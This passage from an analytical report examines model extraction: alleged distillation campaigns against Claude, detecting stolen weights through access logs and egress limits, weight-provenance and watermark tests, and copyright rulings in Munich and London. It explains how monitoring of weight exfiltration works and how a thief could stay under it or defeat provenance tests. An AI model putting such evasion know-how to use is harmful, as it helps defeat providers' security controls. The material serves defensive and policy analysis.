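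Knowing the layer can still reduce the number of queries other attacks need. Finlayson and colleagues estimate that, for a model with this width and vocabulary, getting the full list of scores for one prompt takes about 25,000 queries. Someone who already knows which combinations of scores are possible needs only about 800, because they can calculate the rest. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences of learning the layer and asked whether such attacks pose any greater threat than distillation, which recovers none of the original weights but can copy much of a model's behaviour.

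## What providers' own records show about mass querying and stolen weights

Distillation, or training a model on another model's answers, needs no special access. A single exchange looks like any other customer's, and the pattern appears only across many accounts, in records that the provider alone holds. The provider also has the records that might reveal a theft of the weights, such as logs of who opened the files. Outsiders can rarely check these records, and the companies that publish figures are usually accusing a competitor.

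### What the provider counts

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), posted on February 23, is one of the most detailed public accounts. In it, the company accuses three Chinese AI developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, and it describes the activity as a violation of its terms of service and regional restrictions. Fortune (2026) reported this as an alleged violation of "corporate law", a claim that isn't in the post.

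Anthropic counted more than 13 million exchanges for MiniMax, 3.4 million for Moonshot and 150,000 for DeepSeek. It doesn't define an exchange, but the word presumably means one request and its answer. These totals are hard to compare because the topics differed. MiniMax mostly sought coding and tool use by agents, programs that let a model work through a task in many steps. One such task can take dozens of requests, while a reasoning question may take only one. MiniMax's total is about 87 times DeepSeek's, but it may not cover 87 times as many problems.

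Anthropic lists three hallmarks of distillation: a huge number of requests on a few subjects, very repetitive prompts, and content especially useful for training. In its example, variations of a harmless-looking instruction to act as an expert data analyst arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) adds warning signs from a government advisory, including round-the-clock use with no idle periods and new subscriptions that reach their limit almost immediately.

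Legitimate customers can show the same signs. A firm that uses Claude to sort its emails may send the same prompt thousands of times, day and night. If a service had 10 million ordinary accounts, a detector with a false-positive rate of 0.1% would flag 10,000 of them, which is large compared with the 24,000 in Anthropic's claim. Anthropic's post doesn't include a false-positive rate.

### From an account to a company

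To attribute a campaign, the provider groups accounts that seem to have one operator, then looks for evidence linking the group to an organization. For DeepSeek, Anthropic cites identical usage patterns, shared payment methods and coordinated timing. It says that request metadata, the technical details that accompany each prompt, then led it to specific researchers at the company. In the Moonshot campaign, the metadata matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. For MiniMax, Anthropic relied on metadata and infrastructure, and checked the campaign's timing against the company's public product plans. In some cases, other companies had seen the same activity on their own platforms.

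If the records are as Anthropic describes them, they are much stronger evidence than a suspicious traffic pattern. The timing is probably the weakest part. When Anthropic released a new model during the MiniMax campaign, the operators moved nearly half of their traffic to it within 24 hours, but many ordinary customers also switch to a new model on its first day. Anthropic's "high confidence" in its attributions is a judgement, not a measured error rate. Anthropic says it published the post to make the evidence available, but the post describes the records without including them. Anthropic has a reasonable motive for withholding the records, since they would show the operators how they were identified.

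OpenAI had made a similar accusation eleven days earlier, in a memo to the U.S. House committee on competition with China. According to The News, OpenAI wrote that accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions, and that the employees had written code to collect answers for distillation. Taipei Times (2026) reports that OpenAI also described "new, obfuscated methods" of avoiding its defences. These passages describe conduct and intent but include no count of accounts or exchanges to compare with Anthropic's. Mahmood says in written testimony to the same committee that Google and xAI have made similar accusations.

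### Why the later counts are so much higher

On June 10, Anthropic wrote to two U.S. senators about Alibaba, the Chinese technology company behind the Qwen models. The letter alleged more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic called this the largest known distillation attack against it. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba Of Large-Scale AI Theft* attributes the letter to Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy. A spokesperson declined to go into detail, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba*.

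Three months later, Anthropic published a threat report with much higher figures. Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026) and Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) summarize it. Infobae lists seven accused companies, including Zhipu, known outside China as Z.ai.

| Disclosed | Company | Period | Exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|
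| February | DeepSeek | not stated | over 150,000 |
| February | Moonshot | not stated | over 3.4 million |
| February | MiniMax | not stated | over 13 million |
| June | Alibaba | April 22 to June 5 | over 28.8 million |
| September | Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million |
| September | Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million |
| September | DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million |
| September | Zhipu | June to July | over 3.4 million |

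The two Alibaba counts overlap by five weeks. If they describe the same operation and the June count was complete, more than 122 million exchanges must have taken place in the 56 days after June 5. That is about 2.2 million a day, more than triple the 640,000 a day in the period covered by the letter. This rate is possible, since Anthropic reports a peak of almost 3 million a day. But Anthropic may also have later found activity in its logs that it had missed in June, in which case the June count was far too low.

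The reported number of accounts, by contrast, fell from almost 25,000 in June to "more than 3,500" in September. Infobae's wording could mean that 3,500 was the number in use at the peak. If it is the total, the accounts averaged about 43,000 exchanges each, compared with about 1,150 in the June letter. Exame reports that all the accounts in the September count used a single fixed prompt, which Anthropic took as proof of one coordinated effort. Searching for a prompt and searching for suspicious accounts can easily produce different lists, so the figures don't show whether Alibaba's operators used fewer accounts over time.

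Resellers make accounts an even less reliable unit. Lawfare describes a chain of intermediaries that sell American AI services to customers in China, many of whom presumably just want to use the model. Anthropic found one network of more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts that mixed distillation with unrelated customers' requests. It doesn't say whether these accounts are among the 24,000 in its February total, or whether it removed the other customers' requests before counting exchanges. The fixed prompt in the September report would be a better way to separate distillation from other requests, provided nobody else was using it.

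### The American government's advisory

On September 8, the NSA, CISA and FBI published their own accusation, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They wrote that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had extracted "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges" from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge.

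Support from government agencies makes the companies' claims more credible, but the advisory's list of models conflicts with its dates. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek used "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train its R1 and V3 models. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out the month after. Neither could have contributed to the original R1, which the advisory dates to early 2025. DeepSeek released updated versions of V3 later that year, so the dates may be wrong rather than the list.

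The entry on Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released under a permissive licence. It also lists Gemini 2.5 Flash-Image and Nano Banana separately, although the second is a nickname for the first. These problems don't disprove the main accusation, but they make the length of these lists an unreliable measure of the misconduct.

The agencies also conclude from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the "critical core" of these companies' development rather than a supplement to it. Scale can show that a company put effort into collecting answers, but not how much its models depend on them.

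The advisory calls DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. But at list prices, that data may have been cheap. Exame cites a price of $50 per million output tokens for Anthropic's Fable model, and at that rate even 10 billion tokens would cost $500,000. DeepSeek would have saved more by not having to do the research itself, but that saving is much harder to price.

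### Replies and objections

The accused companies have said little in the reports cited here. DeepSeek and its parent company, High-Flyer, did not immediately respond to Reuters about OpenAI's memo, according to The News. Alibaba had not answered a request for comment when the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, covered the June letter in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). In April, a White House memo accused mostly China-based groups of "industrial-scale campaigns", according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The Chinese government, by contrast, responded directly through its embassy, which called the claim "pure slander", according to PC Gamer.

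Chen and Zhang quote Tian Feng, a former dean of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who says that Anthropic wants to hold back Chinese competitors and that distillation is common throughout the industry. Tian has an interest in the dispute, since Anthropic named SenseTime in September. Distillation is common, as Anthropic concedes in its February post, but that doesn't answer the claim that these companies used fraudulent accounts to do it, and neither of his points is evidence against the counts.

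Anthropic has interests of its own. It has long supported limits on chip exports to China, and it argues in the February post that distillation strengthens the case for them. In the June letter, it asked Congress to penalize the Chinese companies. Music Business Worldwide notes that Anthropic is also defending itself against music publishers who accuse it of training Claude on song lyrics without a licence. That dispute may make Anthropic's complaint look inconsistent, but it doesn't affect whether the traffic records are accurate.

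### Why exchanges don't measure capability

A provider's logs contain the questions a developer sent and the answers it received, but very little about what the developer's model could already do, how the developer chose the questions or how it used the answers. The amount the model learns depends on all three. In an invented example, a model that solves 60% of a set of coding problems might reach 61% after training on a million answers to easy problems, but 70% after training on 50,000 answers to problems it used to fail.

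The amount of information extracted also depends on the length of the answers. Sixteen million exchanges would contain 3.2 billion tokens at 200 tokens each, but 80 billion at 5,000 tokens each. Anthropic reports that DeepSeek sometimes had Claude grade answers, to train a model by rewarding better ones. A grade from 1 to 10 carries at most about 3.3 bits of information, far less than a worked solution, but each counts as one exchange.

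A small number of exchanges can still matter a great deal, so the 150,000 in Anthropic's February post are not negligible, even though MiniMax made 87 times as many. When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, it also published smaller models trained on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1, and these inherited much of R1's reasoning ability.

Many of the exchanges may never have become training data. According to Infobae, Anthropic says that Moonshot forwarded about 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude in ten days and presented Claude's answers as its own model's. Anthropic accuses DeepSeek of something similar. This would seriously deceive customers, but it is distillation only if the company also kept the answers and trained on them. Forwarding requests may partly explain why DeepSeek's count for two weeks in July was about 80 times the total that Anthropic had reported in February.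 The advisory also says that MiniMax's staff used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, for their own software work, and Infobae reports that Alibaba used Claude to develop training infrastructure. Such use may speed up a competitor's research without copying any of Claude's abilities into its model.

The defences can weaken the link further. Help Net Security reports that the agencies advise providers to alter their answers to suspected distillers or quietly redirect their queries to a less capable model. The provider will still record every exchange, but each one will be less useful to the distiller. The same practice could spoil the outside tests of memorization described earlier, because a researcher who sends a chat service thousands of similar prompts looks a lot like a distiller and could unknowingly measure a different model.

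Anthropic writes that the Chinese companies' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. The best check would be to train the same model with and without Claude's answers and compare the results, but only the accused companies could do that. Others can test the finished model for resemblances to Claude, but those tests can't show how it would have performed without Claude's answers.

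### Looking for a stolen weight file

A thief can copy the weights without querying the model, so prompt records won't reveal the theft. The provider has to rely on access logs, which record who or what read a file, when and from where. Every server that runs the model has to load the whole file, so investigators look for a read by an account with no reason to load the model, or a copy in a place that doesn't run it. If the thief is an employee who works with the weights every day, the log may show nothing unusual. An intruder with enough control of the system may also be able to change the log.

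The other main source of evidence is the amount of data leaving the provider's network. Weight files are much larger than most of what a company sends out, so a sudden transfer of that size should be noticeable. In May 2025, when Anthropic introduced stricter security for Claude Opus 4, it said it had begun limiting how fast data could leave the systems holding its weights. It called these controls preliminary and did not publish the limit.

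The time that a theft would take is easy to calculate:

days needed = size of the file ÷ (daily outgoing traffic × share the thief can use)

For a provider that sends out one terabyte a day:

| Size of the file | Share of the traffic available to the thief | Days needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 terabyte | 100% | 1 |
| 1 terabyte | 10% | 10 |
| 1 terabyte | 0.5% | 200 |
| 250 gigabytes | 0.5% | 50 |

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) estimates that the monitoring it tested on a 30-billion-parameter open model would let a thief use less than 0.5% of the traffic to smuggle out weights.

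A provider could not reliably detect the theft of a model's weights by measuring total traffic. Suppose daily traffic averages one terabyte, with a standard deviation of about 50 gigabytes, and a thief copies a one-terabyte file of weights over 200 days. The theft adds 5 gigabytes a day, or 0.5% of the average, which no one would notice on any one day. If daily traffic varies independently, the standard deviation of the 200-day total is about 700 gigabytes. An excess of at least one terabyte would then occur by chance about 8% of the time, even if the provider knew the true average exactly, so the total could look fairly normal after the whole file had been stolen.

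A delay of 200 days is useful even if nobody detects the copying itself, because it gives the provider more chances to find the intruder by other means. The thief could also easily finish after a newer version of the model had come out. The campaigns that Infobae describes, all from the middle of 2026, targeted Claude Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8.

### Why bytes are a poor measure of value

The last row of the table describes a compressed copy. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and 35 gigabytes at 4 bits, and the smaller version usually works almost as well. A provider that reports the theft of 35 gigabytes as "a quarter of the model" could therefore be describing the theft of a copy with nearly all of the model's value.

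The number of bytes stolen can be a poor measure of the loss. Someone who copies half of a model's layers has half the bytes but can't run the model. If the file is encrypted, even a complete copy is useless without the key, which may be only 32 bytes long, so a thief who already has the file gains more from the key than from another terabyte of data. Some companies adapt an open model by training a small set of added weights. These weights are a tiny part of the finished system but may contain everything of value that the company owns.

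A useful report of a theft would state which files were taken, the precision of the weights, whether the files were encrypted and whether they are enough to run the model. The byte count alone mainly helps to rule out possibilities. If only 1 gigabyte was sent out over the network during the whole period, nobody took a 35-gigabyte model that way, though someone could have carried it out on a drive.

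### What RAND's security levels grade

In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the research organization RAND proposed five security levels for developers. They are easy to mistake for a scale of leakage. Rinberg and colleagues summarize them by the kind of attack that each level can probably stop:

| Level | Attacks that the defences can probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Attempts by amateurs |
| SL2 | Most opportunistic attacks by professionals, with moderate effort or no particular target |
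| SL3 | Attacks by cybercrime syndicates or insiders |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by the leading cyber-capable institutions |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable of these institutions |

The levels describe a developer's defences, not whether its weights have been stolen. A company at SL1 may never have lost a file, perhaps because nobody has tried to take one. If a company lost its best model and then improved its security, it could move from SL2 to SL4 while the thief still had the model. The levels also don't distinguish stealing one layer from stealing a complete model. They can help an outsider judge how likely a theft is and how much to trust a company's statement that it has found none, since a weakly defended company is also less likely to notice a theft.

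### Leaks that became public

The best-known leaks of weights didn't involve a break-in at the developer. In February 2023, Meta offered LLaMA, its first widely used language model, to researchers who applied for access. About a week later, someone posted a link to the weights on the message board 4chan, and anyone could download them. The four sizes of the model total about 117 billion parameters, or some 235 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter. Monitoring Meta's outgoing traffic would hardly have helped, because Meta was deliberately sending the files to approved users.

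In January 2024, an anonymous user uploaded a 70-billion-parameter model called Miqu to Hugging Face. Arthur Mensch, head of the French company Mistral, soon confirmed that an employee of one of its early customers had leaked an older Mistral model. The leaked copy was compressed to far fewer bytes than the original weights, but people could still run it. Mensch also said it carried a watermark, a hidden mark that can help identify a copy.

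A break-in at an AI company can happen without the theft of model weights. The *New York Times* reported in July 2024 that a hacker had entered OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023 and taken details from employees' discussions of the company's technology. According to the newspaper, the hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models.

Public reports can't show how many times model weights have been stolen. A company may not know that someone has copied its weights, and if it finds out, it may not have to tell anyone, depending on the law where it operates.

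## Testing a suspect model for copied weights or behaviour

If a copied model reappears as someone else's product, the original developer can test that product for signs of copying, even if it found no evidence of theft in its own logs. The strongest tests compare the weights of the two models. If the suspect model is available only through a chat page or programming interface, the developer has to rely on its answers. Distillation is even harder to prove, because the copy need not contain any of the original weights.

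### Comparing two sets of weights

A model trained from scratch starts with random weights, which training then adjusts. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) presents tests of whether two models had separate random starts. The null hypothesis is that they did, which makes their weights statistically independent. Two such models count as independent even if they were trained on the same data or one was trained on the other's answers.

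The tests work because a layer's neurons have no natural order. The starting weights are random, so training was equally likely to produce the same model with its neurons in any other order. An investigator can therefore shuffle the original model's neurons to make as many controls as needed. If the two models are independent, the original should be no more similar to the suspect than its shuffled copies are. If it is more similar than all of 99 shuffled copies, the p-value is 1 in 100, as with 99 control texts.

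A faster version pairs each neuron in one model with a similar neuron in the other, then measures how closely the positions of the paired neurons agree. Five neurons can be ordered in 120 ways, so two independent models with five neurons in a layer would agree on every position once in 120 times. Real layers have thousands of neurons, so even weak agreement can be very strong evidence that the models are not independent.

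Zhu and colleagues tried the tests on all 210 pairs of 21 public models that share Llama 7B's architecture. According to public documentation, 69 of the pairs had a common origin, and the faster version gave extremely small p-values for all of them. The p-value was below 10⁻³⁰⁷ for Llama 2 and Llemma, a mathematics model made by training Llama 2 on another 750 billion tokens. For Llama 2 and four independent models, the p-values ranged from 0.16 to 0.88. Comparing output probabilities worked much less well. By that measure, Llama 2 was closer to the original Llama, which was initialized separately, than to Code Llama, which Meta built from Llama 2.

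The researchers also trained two OLMo models on the same data from different random starts and compared them at four points in training. The lowest of the 16 p-values was 0.027, which is unremarkable for 16 tests. But the comparison stopped at 18 billion tokens, a small fraction of a normal training run.

A low p-value shows that two models have a common origin, but not which came first or whether anyone broke a rule. Zhu and colleagues linked Miqu, the leaked Mistral model, to Llama 2 70B, whose weights Meta had released publicly. Two companies that each fine-tune Llama 2 will also have related models, although neither has taken anything from the other.

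Someone who reorders the neurons of a copied model can defeat these tests. Zhu and colleagues designed another test that matches the two models' neurons twice, each time using a different part of the same layer. The two parts must keep their neurons in the same order for a model to work. If the two matchings agree, the models are related. This test does not give exact p-values, but its results on 141 pairs of independent models were distributed as p-values should be. It still detected the link between Llama 2 and one of its fine-tuned versions after the researchers retrained individual layers from scratch.

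The test also works on models of different sizes, so it can detect some kinds of compression. Meta made Llama 3.2 3B by removing parts of Llama 3.1 8B, and the test identified which layers Meta had kept. Zhu and colleagues also found the shared parts in a model that combined some layers from Mistral 7B with other layers. Averaging several fine-tuned versions of a model, or rounding its weights to fewer bits, should also leave most of the neurons aligned.

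### The Pangu and Qwen dispute

On July 4, 2025, a group called HonestAGI accused Huawei of building its Pangu Pro MoE model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Because Qwen's weights were public, the accusation was of plagiarism and false reporting rather than a break-in. The group's paper, *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025), relies mainly on an average correlation of 0.927 between the two models. Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the claim the next day, saying that Pangu was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models" (Reuters, *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's*, 2025).

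Each layer of these models has four tables of attention weights, which control how the tokens in a text influence each other. Yoon and colleagues calculated the standard deviation of the weights in each table, then checked whether it rose and fell from layer to layer in the same way in both models. The correlations were 0.867 for the query tables, 0.928 for the key tables, 0.939 for the value tables and 0.973 for the output tables.

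Two unrelated models can score highly on such a measure. Suppose the spread in the successive layers of one five-layer model is 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and in another it is 2, 3, 5, 6 and 9. The correlation is 0.98 because both rise with depth. The usual formula for the p-value of a correlation doesn't correct for this, because it treats every layer as independent evidence, and neighbouring layers are often similar.

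Whether 0.927 suggests copying therefore depends on how high independent models score. Yoon and colleagues compared twelve models and found that most correlations were between 0.3 and 0.7, which makes Pangu's score look suspicious. But within the Qwen family, correlations ranged from 0.4 to 0.9. Some of those models may share weights, but models of different sizes usually start from separate random weights. If a similar training recipe can produce a correlation of 0.9 without any copying, 0.927 is much weaker evidence. The paper's checks on known cases show that the measure detects real copies, but they don't show how often it gives false alarms.

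Zhang (2025), writing for the Chinese technology site TMTPost, reports that commenters considered standard deviations insufficient evidence. Critics also argued that the measure flags unrelated models. HonestAGI conceded in its GitHub reply, *LLM Fingerprint*, that some other models overlap in the value and output tables, the two where Pangu's correlation was highest, but argued that Pangu matched Qwen in too many other parts for coincidence. However, those matches aren't independent evidence if a single cause, such as a similar training recipe, affects them all.

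However, the measure identified 99.2% of related pairs at a false-positive rate of 1% in a benchmark reported in *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology* (Zhang and Goldstein, 2025). The false-positive rate depends on which unrelated pairs the benchmark includes. Even at 1%, comparing every pair among twelve unrelated models (66 pairs) would give about an even chance of at least one false alarm if the errors were independent. Other measures have worse problems. *FNF* (2026) reports that CKA, a common way to compare models' internal activity, gives high scores even to clearly unrelated models.

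To support a claim at the 1% level by ranking Pangu against other models, a tester would need at least 99 independent models with a similar design and training. That many probably don't exist, which is why shuffling neurons to create controls is useful. Zhang and Goldstein's own method also gives a p-value, by comparing the numbers each model uses to represent the same tokens. It works even when vocabularies only partly overlap, as Pangu's and Qwen's do. Both models are public, so outsiders can run tests like these.

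HonestAGI also found a copyright notice naming the Qwen team in Huawei's code, but a developer can reuse published code without copying any weights. The group's analysis later disappeared from GitHub, though The Decoder notes that an archived copy survives. The 0.927 figure was a good reason to investigate further, but it doesn't establish that Huawei copied Qwen.

### When only the answers are available

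Comparing the answers of two models has the same problem with baselines. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, tried a published similarity score on two Pythia models from separate training runs on versions of the same text collection. The pair scored 0.80, higher than the 0.77 between one of them and its fine-tuned version. Ten unrelated models scored between 0.49 and 0.65. With those ten as the baseline, the test would have wrongly linked the two Pythia models with a p-value of about 1 in 100,000. The ten models were poor controls because they had trained on different data.

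A developer can plant a fingerprint in a model before release, for example by fine-tuning it on a secret random string. If a suspect model completes the string from its opening, it is very probably a copy. The test can take only a few queries, and the chance of a coincidence can be as low as for any canary. But the developer has to add the fingerprint before anyone copies the model, and if the developer reveals the string as proof, copiers learn what to remove. Further fine-tuning or averaging the model with one that lacks the fingerprint can also weaken it. Mild compression is less likely to erase it.

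Unusual training data can serve as an accidental fingerprint. Zhang and Goldstein describe a case in which questions about rare ancient Chinese inscriptions helped link the model Llama3-V to another model, MiniCPM.

Kuditipudi and colleagues developed a test that needs no preparation. The developer checks whether the suspect model gives higher probabilities to texts that came later in the developer's own training run. Models tend to remember text from late in training better, as in the Hubble experiments. Developers normally shuffle their training data, so an unrelated model's probabilities should not tend to rise with the order of that run, even if it trained on the same texts.

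The correlation is typically only 0.001 to 0.1, so the test needs many queries. For a correlation of 0.01, 100,000 texts give a p-value of about 1 in 1,300, while a million give about 10⁻²³. As in membership tests, comparing the scores with those of a similar but independent model helps greatly. In one test with 20 million tokens, this lowered the p-value from 0.21 to about 10⁻¹⁹.

The researchers tested more than 40 fine-tuned versions of Pythia and OLMo models, including some made by averaging. The p-value was 10⁻⁸ or less for all but six of these, and above 0.1 for each of six unrelated models. The appendix gives the sample sizes as 100,000 texts of 64 tokens for Pythia and between one and five million for OLMo. The main text gives much smaller totals, perhaps because of a mix-up between texts and tokens. The test also showed that one public Pythia model had almost certainly been trained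 on a different version of the data than its documentation states.

Further training weakens the signal. After one OLMo model had trained on another 2.3 trillion tokens, the test needed 256 million tokens of queries to reach a p-value below 1 in 10,000. Compression by rounding would probably add some noise to the probabilities and increase the number of queries needed.

The test can also work without access to probabilities. With three million prompts and one sampled token for each, the p-value for OLMo 7B was 0.00016. Kuditipudi and colleagues estimate that testing eight million short texts would cost about $179 at May 2025 prices for GPT-4.1 mini. But their calculation implies 56 million requests, more than three times the number of exchanges Anthropic alleged in February. The suspect's operator could easily notice these requests and block them or alter the answers.

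Outsiders can't check the result without the order of the training data, which most developers keep secret. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that a developer could disclose the order for only part of the data, such as the Wikipedia articles.

### When only the behaviour was copied

Zhu and colleagues count a distilled model as independent unless it also started from the original's weights. DistilGPT2 did, and their tests linked it to GPT-2. Without shared weights, similar answers are weak evidence of copying. Zhang and Goldstein cite research by Jiang and colleagues in which models of different origin gave nearly identical answers to many open-ended prompts. A model that introduces itself as ChatGPT may simply have trained on web pages containing ChatGPT conversations.

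A provider can get better evidence by watermarking its model's answers. A common method uses a secret key to divide the vocabulary into "green" and "red" tokens, changing the division with each token, and makes the model slightly favour green ones. *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024) shows that a model fine-tuned on watermarked answers picks up a detectable trace of the watermark.

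Suppose half of all tokens should be green by chance, but a suspect model produces 51%. In 1,000 tokens, that is 10 more than expected, which could easily happen by chance. In 100,000 tokens, it is 1,000 more, and an excess that large would occur by chance less than one time in a billion, provided the tester counts repeated phrases only once. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025), a thesis that includes the same study, reports p-values below 0.00001 even when only 5% of the training text had a watermark. Without a watermark, the study found that this kind of training was difficult to detect in the most realistic conditions.

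A distilled model can easily lose the trace of a watermark. *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* (2023) finds that models can learn to produce watermarked text themselves but lose this ability after fine-tuning on ordinary text. Averaging the model with an unmarked one would probably weaken the trace too, while mild compression should weaken it less. A negative result is therefore poor evidence that no distillation took place.

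A positive result shows that the model probably trained on watermarked text, but not how its developer obtained that text. Collecting a provider's watermarked answers from public web pages could leave the same trace in the model as querying the service through thousands of fraudulent accounts.

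## What courts, regulators and reporting laws count as extraction

Courts and regulators also have to decide whether a model leaked something, but few use researchers' thresholds. A leak can break copyright law without concerning a privacy regulator or reaching the office that collects reports of stolen weights.

### Nine songs in Munich

On November 11, 2025, a regional court in Munich ruled that GPT-4 and GPT-4o contained unlawful copies of the lyrics of nine German songs, and that ChatGPT made further copies when it displayed them (LG München I, *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell*, 2025). GEMA, a society that manages music rights, had sued OpenAI.

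GEMA's lawyers asked ChatGPT for the lyrics of each song by title, then for the chorus or a verse. Some of these chats used customized versions of GPT-4o, whose instructions described the chatbot as an expert that knows all song lyrics and can reproduce them in full. The lawyers switched off web search in these versions, so the text could not have come from a lyrics site. OpenAI did not dispute that the lyrics were in its training data, so GEMA didn't need a membership test. The court compared the outputs with the originals and concluded that the models had memorized the lyrics. It considered this comparison sufficient, though Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT* also mentions token probabilities "often close to 100%".

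The court ruled out coincidence because the lyrics were long and complex. That reasoning is convincing for the five songs that ChatGPT reproduced at length, but less so for Herbert Grönemeyer's "Männer" ("Men"). For that song, the court relied on the first four lines, which total 15 words, and four of those are "Männer", which was in the question. Researchers usually require a match of about 37 words. The court's reasons for finding memorization also don't include a control, such as asking for the lyrics of a song released after training. Memorization is still the best explanation, since the model had trained on the song and got the other eleven words right and in order, but the evidence is much weaker than for a whole song.

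Copyright law also treats match length differently. The court asked whether the original, creative elements of a song were recognizable in the output, and held that the 15 words were a protected work in their own right. It reached the same conclusion about the 25-word chorus of another song, "36 Grad". ChatGPT had added an invented verse after that chorus, which would lower a similarity score but did not affect whether the output infringed.

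OpenAI argued that GEMA had provoked the outputs. To show how a user can do this, it gave ChatGPT thirteen puzzles, including six times six and the surname of Germany's goalkeeper at the 2014 World Cup, and had it string the answers together, which produced lines from two of the songs. The court agreed that users can provoke an output, but found that GEMA's short questions were nothing like OpenAI's puzzles.

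In German law, a copy is any physical fixation of a work that can make it perceptible to people, directly or with the help of equipment. The court found that the models met this definition because they could generate text in which the lyrics were recognizable. GEMA did not have to show where in the weights the lyrics were, and the lyrics could count as copied even though the weights only produce probabilities. The court compared the weights to an MP3 file, which leaves out part of the original recording but is still a copy.

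LG München I held that a copy can exist even if perceiving it is difficult or takes special knowledge, such as full access to the model's parameters. Under that rule, a passage that only a researcher with the weights could extract might make the model an infringing copy. But the lyrics in GEMA's case were easy to extract, so the court did not need to decide this point, and another court could treat it as a side remark.

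OpenAI also relied on an exception in EU law that allows copying for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections. The court accepted that the exception covers assembling training data, but not copies that remain in the finished model. OpenAI had called memorized outputs a "rare bug", but the court answered that an accidental copy does nothing for data mining, so the exception can't cover it. Wyczik, in *Lost in (incidental) memorization*, objects that this treats an accidental by-product of training as copying and undermines the purpose of the exception. The court's reading of the text is reasonable, but it means that if nobody can train a large model without some memorization, the exception does not cover training on protected works. The court accepted that consequence.

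The court ordered OpenAI to stop, to disclose how much it had copied and earned, and to pay damages. It also found OpenAI at least negligent, because researchers had told the company years earlier about memorization in its models. The ruling is not final. OpenAI appealed to Munich's higher regional court, and Lemley and Cooper still described the appeal as pending in 2026.

In a second case, LG München I (2026) ordered the developer of a music-generating model to stop copying five musical works and the chorus of a sixth. The order's first item covers copying in the United States to train the model. Such copying happens before the model exists, so it can be unlawful even if nobody extracts any of the music from the model.

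### Getty's photographs in London

A week before the first Munich ruling, the High Court in London reached what looks like the opposite result. Getty Images, a photo agency, had sued Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion. Tobitt (2025) reports that Getty dropped a key part of its case during the trial because it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK. Getty kept its claim for secondary infringement, which covers importing or distributing an "infringing copy" made elsewhere.

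According to Slaughter and May's *High Court grants Getty permission to appeal copyright aspects of Gen AI*, Getty argued that Stable Diffusion's weights were an infringing copy because making them in the UK would have infringed its copyright, not that the model contained its photographs. Barry Sookman's *Copyright infringement and AI insights from Stability AI v Getty* (2025) explains that Getty considered it unnecessary to show any reproduction in the weights. The judge, Joanna Smith, disagreed and held that an infringing copy has to be a copy. *Getty Images v Stability AI* (Adde, 2026) reports that, on the evidence before her, the weights had never contained or stored a copy.

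So the London court did not have to weigh an extraction test against the claim that the model held no copies. Its ruling is weak evidence about how much Stable Diffusion has memorized, and researchers have extracted training images from that model. The law firm Mills & Reeve explains the decision by saying that the model may produce images nearly identical to its training images but does not store them. That distinction is hard to maintain for a memorized picture, because if a short caption produces a near-copy of a particular photograph, most of the information in the copy must have come from the weights.

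The law is still disputed. According to the judgment, the weights "do not directly store the pixel values" of the training images. OpenAI similarly objected in the Munich case that its models only learn patterns, but the court found this irrelevant as long as the lyrics can be reproduced from the model.

In December 2025, the judge gave Getty permission to appeal because the question had "potentially far-reaching ramifications", Tobitt reports. She refused Stability permission to appeal a separate finding on trade marks, according to The IPKat's *Permission to appeal granted in Getty Images v Stability copyright claim*. The Court of Appeal does not appear to have ruled yet. Even if Getty wins, the effect may be limited because, as Taylor Wessing (2026) points out, only the downloadable version of the model brings the weights into the UK. The web version runs on servers abroad, so Stability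 could presumably go on offering it even if downloading the same weights were unlawful.

### How easily the text has to come out

American courts have not yet decided whether a model can be a copy of a book. Two federal judges in California ruled in June 2025 that training on books was fair use, which allows some copying without permission. Both considered the text the models had produced for users.

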